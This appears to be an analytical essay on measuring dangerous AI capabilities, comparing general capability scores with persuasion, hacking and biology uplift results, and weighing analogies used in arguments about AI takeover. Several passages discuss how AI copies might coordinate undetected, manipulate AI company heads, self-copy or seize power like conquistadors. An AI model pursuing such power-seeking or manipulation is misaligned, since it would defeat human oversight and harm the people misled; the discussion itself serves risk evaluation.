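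General capability did not reliably predict how accurate a model's claims were. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were more accurate. But in one experiment, GPT-4.5 was less accurate than its size alone would suggest. More than 30% of its claims were inaccurate, about the same as for a small Llama model and about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

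The researchers also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personalisation and post-training. The average attitude shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate.

### Whether more capable models are more persuasive

Compute is an imperfect measure of general capability, so the weak relation between compute and persuasion doesn't prove that general capability has an equally weak relation to persuasion. The post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive may also have made it better at other things. A direct test would be to plot the persuasive effects of many models against a general capability score such as Epoch AI's index. Chen and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that gains in general capability are driving a substantial increase in persuasiveness, but they didn't run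 this test.

Their results suggest that general capability is at best loosely related to persuasiveness. In their first experiment, Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive of four models, even though xAI, its developer, had reported that it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-level test, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Analysts had described Gemini 3 as the largest jump in general performance in over half a year, but in the second experiment it was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about as persuasive as GPT-5.

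The instructions changed this ranking. Here are the increases in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side in the second experiment, in percentage points:

| | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with one set of instructions and last with the other. The margins of error are wide, but the same instruction also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment. A general score doesn't change with the wording of a persuader's instructions, so it can't predict differences like these. The earlier finding that telling a model to use information is the best approach also seems to depend on the model.

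A rough comparison over time also shows no large increase in persuasiveness. The best combination of methods in the 2025 study, using models available by May of that year, shifted attitudes by 15.9 points. In the later contest with expert debaters and other human persuaders, newer and generally more capable models shifted attitudes by an average of 12.9 points. The topics and instructions differed, so this doesn't show that persuasiveness has fallen. But if persuasiveness had risen as fast as time horizons have, the later figure would probably have been much higher.

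Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The lab tested 18 models with widely varying general capability. On GPQA Diamond, a small Llama model scored 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 78%. Even so, most of the models were in the "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, where the lab calls for stronger safeguards. None reached the yellow zone for hacking.

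This suggests that a model can be fairly persuasive long before it is a capable hacker. But the lab's definition of persuasion includes changing the opinions of other models, which may be much easier to persuade than people. Zones are also a coarse measure, and the yellow line for persuasion may not be as demanding as the one for hacking. The lab did find that newer models were getting gradually worse safety scores on persuasion, so persuasiveness may be somewhat related to general progress.

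Persuasion plausibly depends less on general capability because small models can already write fluent, relevant arguments about pensions or immigration. A better model can add more and better arguments, but the listener still has limited time and patience. Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the speed and length of its responses, which tests of mathematics or coding don't measure.

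### Hacking and biology

Hacking ability seems to follow general capability more closely. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated network attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system. An early version of the same model had reached the limit of METR's time horizon, which mostly measures software work.

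The number of steps in a long attack may also explain why hacking ability can appear suddenly. If the steps are independent and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes them 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. A modest gain in general reliability can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that works about half the time. Persuasion improves more gradually. In the 2025 study, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude shift.

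Epoch AI also has an index for hacking. Its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The index can show that a model is better at hacking than its general score suggests. It can't show whether hacking ability is improving faster than general capability, because the method stretches each specialised scale to match the general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

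The close relation between general scores and hacking ability might not last. Developers train models intensively for coding and long computer tasks, and those skills transfer to hacking. If a company trained a model mainly for medicine or writing, its general score could rise without its hacking ability changing much. A company could also train a small model specifically to find software flaws, and its general score would understate its hacking ability.

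For biology and chemistry, the best evidence concerns models' knowledge. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tests of hazardous knowledge fell on the same axis as ordinary science questions. The best model scored 87.5% on the biology test and 80.9% on the chemistry test, while human experts scored 60.5% and 43.3%. A model with a lot of scientific knowledge apparently also has a lot of dangerous knowledge, unless its developer removes that knowledge or trains the model to refuse.

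But the experts' scores are low because the questions range across a whole field and no expert knows all of it. According to the post, the results reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Someone trying to make a weapon has to get materials, grow or synthesise something, and notice when it has gone wrong. High scores on knowledge tests are weak evidence that a model can guide a beginner through those steps.

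### When a general score gives early warning

A general score is most useful as a warning for autonomous hacking, and for other harms that require a system to do long, complicated work by itself. A rough forecast is possible:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose an attack takes a skilled team 160 hours and the best model's horizon is 16 hours. The horizon has to double 3.3 times to reach 160 hours, which takes about 23 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that a stricter version of the horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, which would shorten the time to about 13 months. There may be even less time, because companies use their models internally before anyone outside can measure them, and 16 hours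 was only a lower bound for a model from spring 2026.

Loss of control also requires this kind of sustained work, such as copying a model onto other computers or improving it without human help. A high score can show that a system is becoming able to do such things, but not whether it would try. Breadth matters most for labour market disruption, since a system that does many jobs tolerably well could displace more people than one that does a single job brilliantly. How quickly employers adopt such systems also matters.

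In biology, models have already outperformed human experts on knowledge tests, so a further rise in the general capability score reveals little about the practical obstacles that remain. Tests of the specific practical steps involved would be more informative.

A model's general capability score is a poor predictor of how persuasive it is. The small Llama model would have ranked far below GPT-4o on general capability, but adding a reward model made it about equally persuasive. A propagandist could do something similar with a downloaded model and hardly change its general score. Regulators who are worried about persuasion should therefore measure it directly, and do so again after every major change in post-training, even if the model hasn't got any bigger.

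General scores are still worth tracking for harms that nobody has written a test for. If a new model suddenly does much better on most benchmarks, it can probably also do things its developer never thought to check. That is a good reason to examine it more closely before release, although the developer can't tell from the score where to look.

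## Analogies used to argue for intelligence or for persuasion

Researchers cannot test the much more capable future models that worry people most, so arguments about them often rest on comparisons with something familiar. Some people argue that general intelligence may be the capability to measure, because humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Others suggest persuasion, since dictators and cult leaders seldom excel at mathematics. Most of these comparisons support a narrower conclusion than people draw from them, and some suggest measuring something other than intelligence or persuasion.

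### Physicists and presidents

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. The most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. Physicists don't run the world.
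2. Rulers are powerful because huge numbers of people trust them or accept their authority, and therefore cooperate with them.
3. AI companies make their systems smarter mainly by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with trust or authority.

He concludes that an AI system could become superhuman at science and technology without gaining much power. He accepts that a machine could also have a politician's skills and drives, but he doesn't think current training leads directly to them.

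Even if power comes from getting people to cooperate, persuasion isn't necessarily the ability that matters, and Patel doesn't say it is. Taking the oath of office doesn't make a president more persuasive, but it lets her command an army. Officials would obey an unpersuasive president too. Being persuasive probably helped her win the election, as did her party, her donors and luck.

Patel's second premise therefore supports measuring authority at least as much as it supports measuring persuasion. For AI systems, that would mean counting the decisions, budgets and passwords people have given them, because a less capable model that can approve a company's payments has more power than a more capable one that can only answer questions.

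Patel also argues that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can build complicated things such as space shuttles. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and acquired a global empire. Patel expects AI to gain influence in a similar way, through automated firms that outcompete other firms rather than through a single AI that outthinks everyone.

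The stronger correlation for countries is weak evidence that smart people benefit their neighbours. One person's income also depends on things like health, parents and luck. Averaging over millions of people cancels out most of these differences, so the correlation would rise even if nobody gained anything from living among smart people. It would be better evidence if an extra point of average IQ were associated with a larger rise in a country's average income than an extra point is in one person's. Even then, wealth could explain part of the relationship, because rich countries have better schools and healthier children, who do better on tests. Trevithick's life is only one example, but it shows the benefit to others more clearly, because an inventor can enrich a country without becoming rich.

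If the group argument is right, it may apply more directly to an AI model than to any person. Trevithick needed investors and customers who had their own plans, whereas a developer can build a workforce from thousands of copies of one model. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could pursue them together in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect.

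Copying has limits, though. Every copy needs computing power, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas Britain's inventors tried different things. The copies would still need bank accounts, contracts and permissions, which people control. But if copies can work together well, the modest link between a person's intelligence and power is a poor guide to what the copies could do. Measuring what a large group of them can achieve together would be more informative.

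### Chief executives and the top 0.1%

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence brings power. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

Their main reason is that the future gets harder to predict the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather, but barely more accurate for a day several months away. An engineer can test a bridge design before construction, whereas it may take years to learn whether a company's strategy works, and its success depends on the reactions of many other people. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer more than a chief executive.

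Their evidence is the average scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, grouped by later occupation, from research by Dal Bó and colleagues. A standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points on most IQ tests.

| Occupation | Average score (1 to 9) | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
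| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that quick processing of information is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average, but leaders score lower than doctors, even when they earn three times as much.

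This weakens the case for intelligence less than it seems to. The scale has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even if every man in a group got the top mark of 9, the group would be only 2 standard deviations above average. The test could not have produced the result Barak and Edelman say they would expect. The comparison with doctors is a little unfair, because medical schools select students largely by their grades, while nobody has to pass an exam to run a company. And the chief executives of larger companies score higher, even though they presumably have to predict the reactions of more people.

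A bigger problem is that 3 standard deviations is too high a bar even if intelligence helps a lot. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. Then

expected intelligence = 0.3 × power

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. A person with one-in-a-million power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. Their expected intelligence is only 0.3 × 4.75 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 121. Roughly one person in 13 is at least that intelligent.

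Even with a correlation of 0.5, most of the very powerful would not be geniuses:

| Correlation between intelligence and power | Expected IQ at one-in-a-million power | Chance of being in the top 0.1% for intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 107 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 121 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 63% |

Reaching the top takes ambition, connections, good timing and luck as well as intelligence. There are far more fairly smart people than brilliant ones, so the person who happens to have everything else is usually only fairly smart.

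But the same model implies that intelligence is a large advantage. With a correlation of 0.3, a person 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence has about a 27-in-a-million chance of reaching that level of power, compared with about 0.3 in a million for a person of average intelligence, a roughly 85-fold difference. The fact that physicists don't run the world is therefore compatible with a physicist's level of intelligence making a person much more likely to run it.

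The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but other Swedish data suggest that it is reasonable. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. An earlier version of the paper (2014) put such executives in the top 0.2% for pay, about 2.9 standard deviations above average. If their cognitive scores are 0.85 standard deviations above average, as in the table of occupations, the implied correlation is 0.85 / 2.9, or about 0.3. This check is rough because it combines two studies that may define large companies differently, and because pay is not the same as power.

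The same research partly supports the view that social skills matter more than abstract reasoning. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability, which includes persistence and emotional stability. This is closer to persuasiveness than what a reasoning test measures, though not quite the same thing. All three traits together still accounted for less than a quarter of the extra pay that chief executives received compared with the rest of the population. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top, but not sufficient.

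*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. An earlier draft reports that municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the people they represented. This was true even after accounting for family background, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the difference.

These studies provide little evidence about the most powerful people. In a country of about ten million, only ten people have one-in-a-million power, too few for a useful average. Sweden is also a peaceful democracy, and the traits that help someone become a mayor there may differ from those that help a dictator seize power elsewhere.

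### Humans and chimpanzees

People who think general intelligence is what matters usually compare species instead of individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of this argument in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. Anyone watching them would have thought it absurd that their descendants would alter DNA or walk on the moon. The argument has two premises:

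1. Humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, even though many animals are stronger.
2. AI systems could one day be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees.

If both are true, such systems could dominate humans, probably by methods that humans can't foresee.

On this view, comparing physicists with presidents is a mistake because all humans are so similar in intelligence. Height might barely predict who scores the most points among professional basketball players, but a toddler still couldn't play. Likewise, a correlation of 0.3 among humans may be very weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

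But the first premise is only partly right. A lone human without tools is no match for a chimpanzee. Barak and Edelman argue that the human ability to pass on knowledge may have mattered more than the gap in intelligence between individual humans and chimpanzees. Newton was not necessarily smarter than Archimedes, but he could build on many more discoveries. They estimate that the world economy has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, although human brains have hardly changed.

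Chimpanzees would still be at a disadvantage, because their limited ability to learn from each other is itself a lack of intelligence. This suggests that a species needs enough intelligence to accumulate knowledge, and that after that point much of its power comes from numbers and shared knowledge. AI systems are unusually well placed in both respects, because they can be copied and they learn from a large part of what humans have written.

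The second premise is harder to judge. Barak and Edelman compare intelligence to computing. Very simple machines can run only certain programs, but once a machine is flexible enough to run any program, further improvements make it faster or larger and don't give it a new kind of ability. Humans may have already passed a similar threshold. If so, AI would be faster than people but not superior to them in the way that people are superior to chimpanzees. Speed alone could still be enough to worry about, because a system that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could do almost three years of thinking in a day.

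The analogy also leaves out the important fact that chimpanzees did not design humans. They never chose what early humans learned, tested them for dangerous abilities or had a way to switch them off. People can do all of this with AI systems, at least while the systems are only slightly more capable than their developers. This is a reason to measure general capability early and often, since the comparison suggests that people might not always be able to act on the results.

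### Whether charisma counts as intelligence

In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky responds to the claim that success takes charisma as well as intelligence by arguing that the brain produces charisma just as it produces mathematics. He complains that people talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. It defines intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, rather than nerds from jocks, so the term includes an orator's power to move a crowd to tears. *intelligence as privilege escalation* adds that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because the mental skills behind charisma aren't what most people picture when they think of intelligence.

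This may all be true without helping anyone choose a test. The brain also produces a sense of balance, but a mathematics exam would not identify a good tightrope walker. Broadening the definition of intelligence to include charisma makes it more plausible that intelligence is powerful. It also makes current general scores a worse measure of intelligence, because the benchmarks behind them mostly cover science, mathematics and coding.

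A better argument for general capability is that extreme persuasion might require it. According to *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the same website, people in the AI field once suggested building a persuasive AI that would only try to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. The page's reply is that "just talking" is not a narrow task. World leaders would be wary of a machine with a reputation for changing anyone's mind, so it would have to predict their reactions in great detail. A system that could do this could also think about many other things, just as an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

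If this is right, extreme persuasive power would come late in AI development, and a system that had it would probably be dangerous in many other ways. The experiments so far can't settle this, because no model tested came close to being able to convince any person of any claim. They do show that milder persuasion doesn't require exceptional general capability, since a small model with a reward model attached was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Nobody knows how far that kind of specialised training could go before broader abilities became necessary.

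### Demagogues and cult leaders

Some people have gained millions of followers mainly by talking. Others have persuaded a few hundred to give up their savings, their families or their lives. Few of them were outstanding scientists or engineers. An AI system that could persuade as well as they did might do great damage before it excelled at anything else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

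Beth Barnes makes the case in more detail in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written before ChatGPT was released. She treats the most charismatic humans, such as cult leaders, given plenty of time with a person and information about them, as a lower bound on how much persuasion is possible. She suggests that an AI would only need to become the source someone trusts most and get them to come back before the effect of a conversation wore off, rather than change their mind permanently in one conversation.

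Barnes also gives a reason why persuasion might come early. A conversation lasts minutes, and a developer can ask people straight afterwards what they now believe, so it is easy to give the model feedback on whether it succeeded. A plan that takes years to work provides very little feedback. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. That is over 500 times the number that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

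Barak and Edelman make a similar distinction between short and long tasks, but they are sceptical about manipulation. They write that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. The analogy is not very convincing, because the dog has the bone in its mouth and knows exactly what it stands to lose, whereas adults often have to decide whom to trust about things they can't check for themselves, such as pensions, vaccines or foreign wars. Parents also manage to get toys away from children, often by offering them something else.

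Barnes lists better reasons for doubt. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so they probably have few easily exploited weaknesses. MKUltra, an American programme to develop extreme forms of manipulation, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017, despite the parties' spending on persuasion.

Barnes therefore gave fairly low probabilities to the dangerous scenarios, though she calls her numbers "very made-up". In the most extreme scenario, a person who knows that an AI may be lying to them talks to it for as long as they like, and then has an even chance of trusting it more than any other source. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-term plans. She gave 30% to an AI companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated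 partner, and 30% to an assistant that people trust more than their friends.

Barnes's essay is one of the fullest arguments for treating persuasion as a threat of its own, but she thinks this threat is about ten times smaller than the one from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. She also guesses that around a quarter of scenarios like the power-seeking ones would involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society. Persuasion could therefore matter more as one tool of a generally capable system than as a danger by itself.

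Altman's prediction has partly come true. In 2025 and 2026, models beat champion debaters at changing people's opinions by text, though nothing in those experiments resembled Barnes's most extreme scenario. But by then models were also outscoring human experts on broad tests of scientific knowledge, so this limited kind of superhuman persuasion doesn't seem to have come long before superhuman performance at other things.

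### The persuaders history forgot

Famous demagogues are a misleading sample because historians write about the persuaders who succeeded. In a hypothetical population of a million ambitious people, 10,000 are exceptionally persuasive. If 1 in 1,000 of the persuasive people gains a mass following, and 1 in 100,000 of the others does, there will be about 20 famous leaders, and half of them will be exceptionally persuasive. A historian who studied only those 20 would notice how many were persuasive but miss the 9,990 equally persuasive people who never gained a mass following.

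In this example, being exceptionally persuasive makes success a hundred times more likely, but it is still far from enough for success. A speaker who fills stadiums during an economic collapse might have addressed a dozen people in a calmer decade. The correlation example for intelligence also applies to persuasion. If persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.3 with power, people with one-in-a-million power would on average be only 1.4 standard deviations more persuasive than everyone else.

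It is also hard to judge how persuasive a ruler was, because applause is weak evidence once he controls the police and the newspapers. Stalin's audiences had reason to fear what would happen if they stopped clapping. Cult leaders also often control where their followers live, whom they see and what they do with their money. Words may draw followers in, but much of what happens afterwards depends on control that a chatbot doesn't have.

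An AI system could make up for a low success rate by trying more often, but attempts by copies of one model would not be independent. The copies would tend to use similar appeals and compete for the same followers, and people would grow warier after the first few scandals.

A persuader could also target someone who already has authority instead of the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be obvious first targets, and easier to persuade than most people, because they already expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped to create. That is speculation about a few individuals, who also have boards, lawyers and rivals who may object. But the argument requires only modest persuasive ability. Institutions concentrate power in a few people, so using that ability on the right person could do more harm than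 using much greater ability on the public.

### Conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, uses history to argue that a small advantage can be enough. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three conquests:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he had conquered the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
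- Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, had by 1513 seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo argues that better weapons and ships can't fully explain conquests like Cortés's in Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier conquests which promises they could break and which local groups would join them. He concludes that an AI system, or people advised by one, might take over much of the world with only a moderate lead in technology and cunning.

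He denies having picked only the successes, saying that the conquistadors had few failures. But they did have some. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took several hundred men to Florida in 1528, and nearly all of them died. Three successes can show that such a conquest is possible, but not how likely it is.

A reader raised a more serious objection, that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Disease killed an Inca emperor and set off a civil war just before Pizarro arrived, whereas Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such takeovers might need a time of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and confirmed in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall view had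 not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. But Afonso only had to capture and hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about the history, it doesn't clearly favour either intelligence or persuasion. By his account, the conquistadors' main advantage besides technology was experience, and no AI system has experience of conquering the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but nothing in the three cases supports this, since the conquistadors were probably no more intelligent than the people they defeated.

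Their diplomacy was also very different from what persuasion experiments measure. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom already resented Aztec rule. To recruit them, he had to notice this grievance and make an offer, not change their opinions. Both he and Pizarro ruled for a time through captive emperors whom people were used to obeying. A model could be excellent at finding such allies and using such authority without scoring well on a test of attitude shift.

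### Bostrom's six superpowers

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop: hacking, technology research, economic productivity, social manipulation, strategising and intelligence amplification (improving AI systems). Persuasion, listed as social manipulation, is one of several results of intelligence, so the list doesn't support treating it as an alternative to intelligence. The list also allows for a system that is superhuman at one of the six and ordinary at the others.

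Barak and Edelman use the list to argue that AI won't end up in charge. They say hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, not leaders. They expect hardware to limit self-improvement if most progress comes from more computing power. They also doubt that strategising will be a great strength, because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans.

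This argument comes from a time when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and parts of it are out of date. Models can now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or longer, so the boundary between short and long tasks has moved. But a working day is still much shorter than a company's ten-year strategy, where unpredictability may limit any planner, however intelligent.

A system can harm a society without leading it, just as a hacker can shut down a power grid or a chemist can make a poison without having any followers. Barak and Edelman themselves say that people will use AI for warfare and manipulation. Even if they are right that AI is unlikely to rule, it could still be very dangerous when people use its technical skills to do harm, and a test of leadership or charm would not detect that danger.

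## Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Testers can choose a way AI could cause harm, work out which abilities it requires, and write a test for each one, instead of measuring persuasion or general capability. Most lists of these abilities include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and acting for long periods without supervision.

### The case for a list

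People who disagree about whether a model is intelligent can still agree on a test of whether it can break into a practice network, and on what a pass would mean. Arguments about intelligence are often about something other than danger. Some people think intelligence requires consciousness or real understanding, and conclude that a machine without them can't threaten anyone, but the result of the network test doesn't depend on whether the model has either.

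A list can also mislead by making the abilities look separate, as if developers could simply leave out the harmful ones. Several companies are openly trying to build systems that are good at everything, which would include deception. Harmful abilities can also develop as a side effect of useful ones. For example, a program that gets good enough at chess may learn to set traps for its opponent, even though nobody taught it to deceive.

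The evidence so far suggests that some of these abilities arise together. Hacking ability has risen along with coding ability, while persuasiveness has followed general progress much less closely. Testers therefore have good reason to repeat every test on the list after a major upgrade, including tests of abilities that nobody tried to improve. The case for replacing the list with a single score is weaker, because abilities that rise together can still become dangerous years apart.

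### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Most biology tests ask a model written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models help people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

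Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

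People with AI did no better on the main measure, which was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on other measures. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing human cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of these a larger share of the AI group succeeded. From the pooled results, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is probably the best single estimate, although they chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

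The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and surveyed experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

The study is more informative about very large effects. A rough calculation from the nine successes suggests that the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. These models therefore probably would not have enabled an extra one in ten such beginners to finish.

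AI may not have helped more partly because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models also made frequent errors on the most technical task, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to check. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so low use doesn't explain the result.

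The models date from mid-2025, and the best current ones are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. They barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, both of which a real attacker would do. But they also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

AI seems to help beginners far more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet. This study and the laboratory study used different people and tasks, and possibly models of different ages, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, it would be unwise to estimate what someone can do in a laboratory from their results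 on computer-based tasks.

Some developers still rely on written plans when deciding whether to release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its model Beam helps a beginner plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Each plan was assessed against 14 criteria, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial covered only one pathogen.

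The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model, and not with the internet. This is a reasonable way to measure what one more release would add, but it can hide the cumulative increase over several releases. If five models in a row are each 20% more helpful than the one before, the fifth is about 2.5 times as helpful as the model before the first, yet each developer can truthfully report a small increase.

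### Break-ins on a practice network

Cyber tests are easier to run, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, but many are still poor. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks for their cyber study and rejected most of them, often because they were multiple-choice quizzes or needed a language model to mark the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has a useful measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws, and the best score Murray and colleagues recorded on it was 12.5%.

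The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack is more demanding because a model has to link all the steps together. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so both models can do it, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

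Testers get earlier warning if they count completed steps as well as completed attacks. Here is the earlier 32-step example with the average number of completed steps added, assuming that an attempt ends at the first mistake:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see almost none at 90%, even though the model was already getting more than a quarter of the way through. Hong and colleagues' smaller steps are useful because they also reveal partial progress.

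Completing an entire attack in a simulation doesn't show that a model could break into every company. Someone at a real company may notice the intrusion and disconnect the machines. Networks also differ, so a model that does well on one design may get stuck on another.

### AI companies measuring their own research

A system that speeds up AI research would leave less time to prepare for every other danger on the list. Companies mostly measure this ability on their own work. They may track the share of their code that models write, ask staff how much time models save them, or record how often a model finishes a research task without help.

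These figures are hard to interpret even when they are accurate. If AI speeds up only part of the work, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

where *s* is the share of working time that AI affects and *k* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and models make it ten times as fast. Research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times as fast. A company could truthfully report that models wrote nearly all of its code while its research sped up by little more than half. The real gain might be smaller still if experiments have to wait for computing power.

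Companies also decide what to count, and outsiders can rarely check. A high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators, so any bias could go either way. A randomised trial would be much more convincing. Hong and colleagues note that such trials in other fields, including software development, have often produced results that nobody would have predicted from benchmarks. But a company competing with rivals is unlikely to withhold its best model from half its researchers.

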